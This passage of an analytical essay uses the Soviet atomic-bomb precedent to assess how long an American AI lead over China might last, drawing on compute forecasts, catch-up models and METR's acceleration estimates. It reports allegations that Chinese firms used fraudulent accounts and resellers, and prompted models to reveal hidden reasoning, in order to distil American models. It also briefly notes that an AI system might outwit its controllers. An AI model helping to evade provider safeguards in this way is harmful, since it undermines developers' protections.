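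Writers cite the nuclear case as a precedent for the American AI lead, but no published forecast appears to use the monopoly's 49-month length or the overestimation ratio in a calculation. The length would suggest a longer American lead, which is the opposite of what most of these writers use the case to argue. Forty-nine months is seven times Epoch's average lag for Chinese models, so someone who used the monopoly as a base rate and ignored the AI measurements would expect the American lead to be much longer than it is.

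### Forecasts based on compute

Forecasters who give numbers mostly start from compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, defends its scenario in the essay *Why America Wins*, which puts China three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The essay estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the same shares for the performance of large computing clusters in May 2025.

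The AI Futures Project expects a short American lead, despite a fivefold advantage in compute, because progress depends on how much compute a single project has. American chips are spread across many companies, and the group expects the largest American project to have 15 to 20% of the world's compute. It assumes that China will pool most of its chips in one national project with 10%. The leading American project would then have only one and a half to two times as much compute as its Chinese rival. The group also expects algorithmic ideas to keep leaking between companies and countries, which would limit any American advantage in research.

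The essay gives no formula for converting compute into months, so the estimate of three to six months is partly a judgement. The assumption about pooling has not clearly come true, since in October 2026 China Daily still described models from several rival Chinese companies as being near the top of the rankings.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described a much larger possible lead in *2028*, published in May 2026. It estimated the current lead at "at least several months" and argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. In the first of its two scenarios for 2028, they do so, and China does not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, they do not, and China is only a few months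 behind.

According to Anthropic, a lead in compute grows into a lead in algorithms, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments. AI models that help build their successors would strengthen the effect. The company cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

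The main question is why Chinese labs have stayed so close with so much less compute. Anthropic credits their talent but thinks they could not have done it without smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. If the labs' own research explains more of their progress than Anthropic believes, closing those routes would add fewer months to the American lead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, since the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors and protect its models from copying.

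Anthropic and the AI Futures Project disagree less than it seems from their numbers. The three-to-six-month estimate applies if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly. The AI Futures Project expects the lead to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if enforcement stays as it is, but to remain strong to 2035 and beyond if enforcement is strict.

Some Chinese executives also expect the American lead to last. At a conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. He was forecasting how long American companies would stay ahead, not how far ahead they would be. Executives at the conference named limited compute and export controls as major obstacles, which they may have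 had reasons to stress.

A follower's public statements are weak evidence of its progress. Gordin recounts that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". The Soviets were still almost two years from a test, but it suited them to sound as if they already had a weapon.

### How fast a follower could catch up

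The economist Li Gan has worked out what would happen if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. With δ at about 0.106, diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At the start, it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader pauses, diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower relies more and more on its own research. The follower therefore takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag. With diffusion set to zero and everything else unchanged, it would take about 20 months.

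A follower with more compute would catch up faster, taking 4.4 months if it had as much as the leader. Compute also keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that joined the pause and secretly broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the diffusion rate and the follower's research speed so that the model would reproduce them. The 12 months is therefore not a finding about China, and the 81% follows from those choices. The model is useful for showing how the catch-up time changes with compute or diffusion, but it does not predict when China would catch a leader that kept going. Gan, too, cites nuclear history only as a precedent, in this case for arms control agreements between rivals.

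### Applying the 1940s error to a current forecast

Most of the Americans who expected the Soviet bomb later than it came overestimated the wait by a factor of about 1.5 to 5, excluding the CIA's last-minute repetition of its old date. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months by those ratios gives a lead of about 2.4 to 16 months.

| Anthropic's figure | Divided by 1.5 | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
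| 12 months | 8 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 months | 16 months | 4.8 months |

The result, 2.4 to 16 months, illustrates the correction and is not a forecast. The ratios come from predictions of how long it would take for one event to happen, whereas Anthropic's figure is the size of a gap in 2028 and depends on governments adopting particular policies. If they do not, a lead of a few months would match Anthropic's second scenario and would not show that the company had been overconfident.

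The corrected range is also too wide to be informative. It runs from roughly the second scenario to well inside the first and includes most of the lags that analysts measured in 2026.

A better way to look for bias is to check forecasts of the AI lead against what happened. Well before Kimi K3 came out, the AI Futures Project forecast an American lead of three to six months. Kimi K3 was within that range on the Epoch index. The forecast lead was too long by the Artificial Analysis index, which put Kimi K3 closer to the American frontier, and too short by CAISI's tests, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind.

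## Where the comparison between the bomb and AI holds and where it fails

People who cite the Soviet bomb to argue that an American AI lead will be short rarely set out the whole argument. It has four premises:

1. The leader's advantage rests on something the rival can copy or build.
2. People close to the leading project overrate the obstacles in the rival's way.
3. The rival will commit whatever the task takes.
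4. AI resembles the bomb in these respects.

The premises about copying, obstacles and commitment held for the Soviet Union, but they do not necessarily hold for China. The argument also leaves out that AI development has no clear end point and that the leader keeps advancing.

### Uranium and chips

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that both technologies need finite physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs specialised chips. The United States tried to keep both from its rivals. On 16 November 2026 it announced even tighter limits on chip sales to China, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

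The attempt to corner the uranium supply failed because the metal was never rare, and prospectors found more once governments wanted it. The most advanced chips are different because making them requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine circuits with short-wavelength light, and a country that can't buy the machines has to learn to build them.

The nuclear plants of the 1940s resemble chipmaking more closely than uranium ore does. American executives mostly overestimated how long the Soviets would need to copy those plants. James Rafferty of Union Carbide expected a diffusion plant to take them at least ten years, but they tested a bomb with enriched uranium after six. By that precedent, China would master advanced chipmaking sooner than Americans expect.

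Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that China had a reasonable chance of making 7-nanometre chips on a large scale within a few years, and that they would be good enough. Chinese factories could already make chips on this process, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100, and Huawei's chip gave perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip.

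Huawei is not yet producing chips at large scale, if the projection Anthropic cites is right and it produces only 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Two years is a short test, since the Soviets had no plutonium plant running two years after Hiroshima. Still, the evidence so far suggests chips are a harder obstacle than uranium was.

The bomb and AI also differ in how much of the key input a country needs. Once the Soviets had enough plutonium for one bomb, American uranium purchases could no longer delay their first test. Each generation of frontier models has needed more compute than the last, so a country with few chips falls short each time.

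However, chips are harder for inspectors to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, as Sastry and colleagues note in a work reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries without moving them. So although chips are harder to replace than uranium, export controls on them are easier to evade.

### Spies, distillation and stolen weights

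Soviet spies supplied the design of a bomb but no plutonium. Similarly, a Chinese company that distils an American model gets that model's answers but still needs chips to train its own model.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on distillation that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

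The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations that the companies opened fraudulent accounts, bought access through resellers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They also allegedly prompted models to write out the reasoning that providers usually hide. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese labs of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

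Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. More than 300 Chinese documents reviewed by Reuters show that the practice is widespread. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. But documents like these can't show how many months distillation saved, and historians have the same trouble determining how much time the atomic spies saved the Soviet Union.

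The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice. If they are right, distillation shortens the milestone lag without ending American leadership, because a follower that draws level has nothing left to copy. The Soviet example is a reason to doubt this, since Soviet physicists copied the American design for their first bomb but tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb six years later.

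Open-weight models make copying easier still, and they have no real counterpart in the 1940s. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that anyone could download many models one generation behind the best. The Modern War Institute attributes much of recent AI progress, including DeepSeek's, to openly released models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

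A rival that stole a closed model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, would gain more than any atomic spy provided. It would have the finished model, whereas Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, which it still had to build. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, but copying them is trivial for someone with full access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of the problem, told AI Frontiers that nobody can reliably connect a model to the internet and be sure that its weights are safe. The rival would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, and would have to steal again when the next model came out.

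Ideas leak even when no one steals the weights. Hatz summarises Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would get out even under security like that at Los Alamos, so rival teams would stay close behind. The comparison with the bomb is strong on copying, and AI may well be easier to copy than the bomb was.

### Whether insiders overrate the obstacles

The evidence on insiders is mixed. Many American AI leaders took comfort in a lead of six to twelve months until Kimi K3 came out, and their confidence looks like a small version of the mistake of the 1940s. Aschenbrenner may have made the opposite mistake about Chinese chipmaking by underestimating an obstacle.

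Some experts have also underestimated how fast the leader is moving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. People who underestimate the leader's speed will expect too short a lead, whereas Groves expected the American lead to last longer than it did.

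Like Groves, people inside American AI companies have secret information that points to a long lead. They know about unreleased models, which gives them a reason to expect a longer lead than public tests suggest. They could be right, but outsiders can't check.

### Whether China will commit what it takes

Stalin put more than 600,000 people to work on the bomb. China's AI effort in 2026 is much less centralised, with several companies competing. The American agencies said only that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters found that in official documents China encourages distillation but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

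This may understate what China would do if it felt threatened. Aschenbrenner expects the Communist Party to mobilise once it grasps what advanced AI can do, and notes that China built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In the essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that an American victory would start a Chinese crash programme, because China would then know the goal was achievable and have something to imitate. Stalin reacted similarly to Hiroshima, setting up his special committee two weeks later.

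A crash programme would speed up some things more than others. China can build power stations quickly, but extra money and labour may speed up lithography less, because engineers have to solve a long series of problems one after another. Forecasters who assume full Chinese commitment still have to estimate how much time it would save.

### Detecting the rival's progress

American aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test, but according to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials did not believe the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. AI leaves no such physical trace, and the institute expects that neither country will be able to tell exactly when the other has reached superintelligence, and that people may recognise it only gradually.

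Unlike the nuclear monopoly, an AI lead has no single end date, which weakens the comparison considerably. Its length depends on the test and the level of performance, so a forecaster has to choose both before applying any figure from 1949.

Forecasts of an AI lead are also easier to correct because there is no single decisive event. The CIA could repeat its mid-1953 date for more than a year because no test had proved it wrong. Someone who forecasts the gap between American and Chinese models gets new evidence with every major release, and can download an open-weight model and test it. Kimi K3, for example, gave people who had believed in a longer lead reason to revise their estimates within days of its release. An error as large as Groves's would therefore be hard to sustain for four years.

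However, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies have internal models stronger than the ones they sell, and that the recent acceleration is visible only when those are included. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore have the least evidence about the models that contribute most to extending a lead.

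### A leader that keeps moving

The Soviets' first goal, a working bomb, was fixed. The American design they copied was four years old when they tested it in 1949, and it worked as well as it had in 1945. American weapons had improved in the meantime, but that did not make a first Soviet bomb any harder to build. By contrast, a Chinese lab that matches an American model from four years earlier has not caught up, because American models have improved since then. If AI also speeds up the leading lab's research, the gap could widen.

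The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators spent eleven weeks examining the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on METR's main benchmark measure, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

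The effect on the gap depends on whether the follower speeds up too. Suppose the follower starts seven months behind, Epoch's average for Chinese models, and the leader then doubles its pace for a year. The leader advances 24 units, where one unit is a month's progress at the old pace. The table shows the position at the end of the year, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Follower's pace | Gap in capability | Time since the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
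|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 units | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 13 units | 6.5 months | 8.7 months |
| Twice as fast | 7 units | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

If only the leader accelerates, its lead in time grows, however it is measured. If both double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same but the lag in months halves. The measured lag can therefore shrink without the leader losing any ground in capability.

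The methods will probably spread. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks its rivals could use the information, and Ord's argument about leaks implies they will eventually get it.

The acceleration may already be uneven across companies, since METR's estimate of it fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. But METR offers different explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

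A follower that learned the methods might still gain less from them if it had less compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which the pace of research is proportional to √(labour × compute for experiments). To make research two to three times as fast with the same compute, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by four to nine. By the same formula, a follower with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the compute would move half as fast.

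Cotra also notes that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This slows a leader more than a follower, which can copy the leader's ideas.

### What a lead is worth

The atomic monopoly did not give the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union. As late as 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 bombs, and the slow bombers that carried them would have faced new jet fighters. An attack probably could not have destroyed Soviet industry or kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Some people nevertheless think the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted a preventive strike on the Soviet Union. Gwern writes that this plan could in theory have preserved American supremacy but "was never going to happen".

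Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two in artificial general intelligence. It could sabotage Chinese projects, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that governments would choose the drastic options, and without them the lead would run out.

Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, if AI improves so fast that a few months separate human-level systems from far superior ones. To show what better technology can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. For a seven-month lead to amount to 20 years of progress, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as it did then. The doubling METR found in one company's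 AI progress is far short of that, though it could be an early stage of a larger acceleration.

AI avoids one delay that limited the atomic monopoly. The United States needed years to turn its first bomb into a large arsenal, whereas a company with enough chips can run many copies of a model as soon as it has trained it. Putting the model to use may take longer. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread through an economy.

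A lead could also give the leader time to make its systems safe. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might delay by six months to make sure it can control its systems. That delay would use up a two-month lead but not a two-year one. This wouldn't require any action against China, but the leader would have to give up part of its advantage voluntarily.

### Criticisms of the nuclear analogy

Other critics object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons at all. The Modern War Institute points out that nuclear security means controlling people, while AI developers may also have to control a system that can outwit them. Klyman and Piliero stress that private companies lead AI development. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two.

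Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks earlier critics neglected command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, whereas the head of an AI company can decide to release a model, and any harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two writers who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of AI. Public release also affects how long a lead lasts, because it gives rivals a model to study and distil.

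Hatz accepts that AI and the bomb differ greatly but argues that the comparison is still useful. In the works Hatz reviewed, researchers draw on nuclear history for warnings about failed policies, examples of radical proposals that governments once took seriously, and concepts such as deterrence. None of these uses requires AI to be much like the bomb. The Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because they thought it would preserve American dominance. One of the works concludes that China would see an AI agreement that locked in an American lead the same way. Hatz adds that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

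This is a good defence of using nuclear history to think about policy. It gives less support to forecasts based on the atomic monopoly, because a figure such as 49 months applies to AI only if the causes that produced it are present there too.
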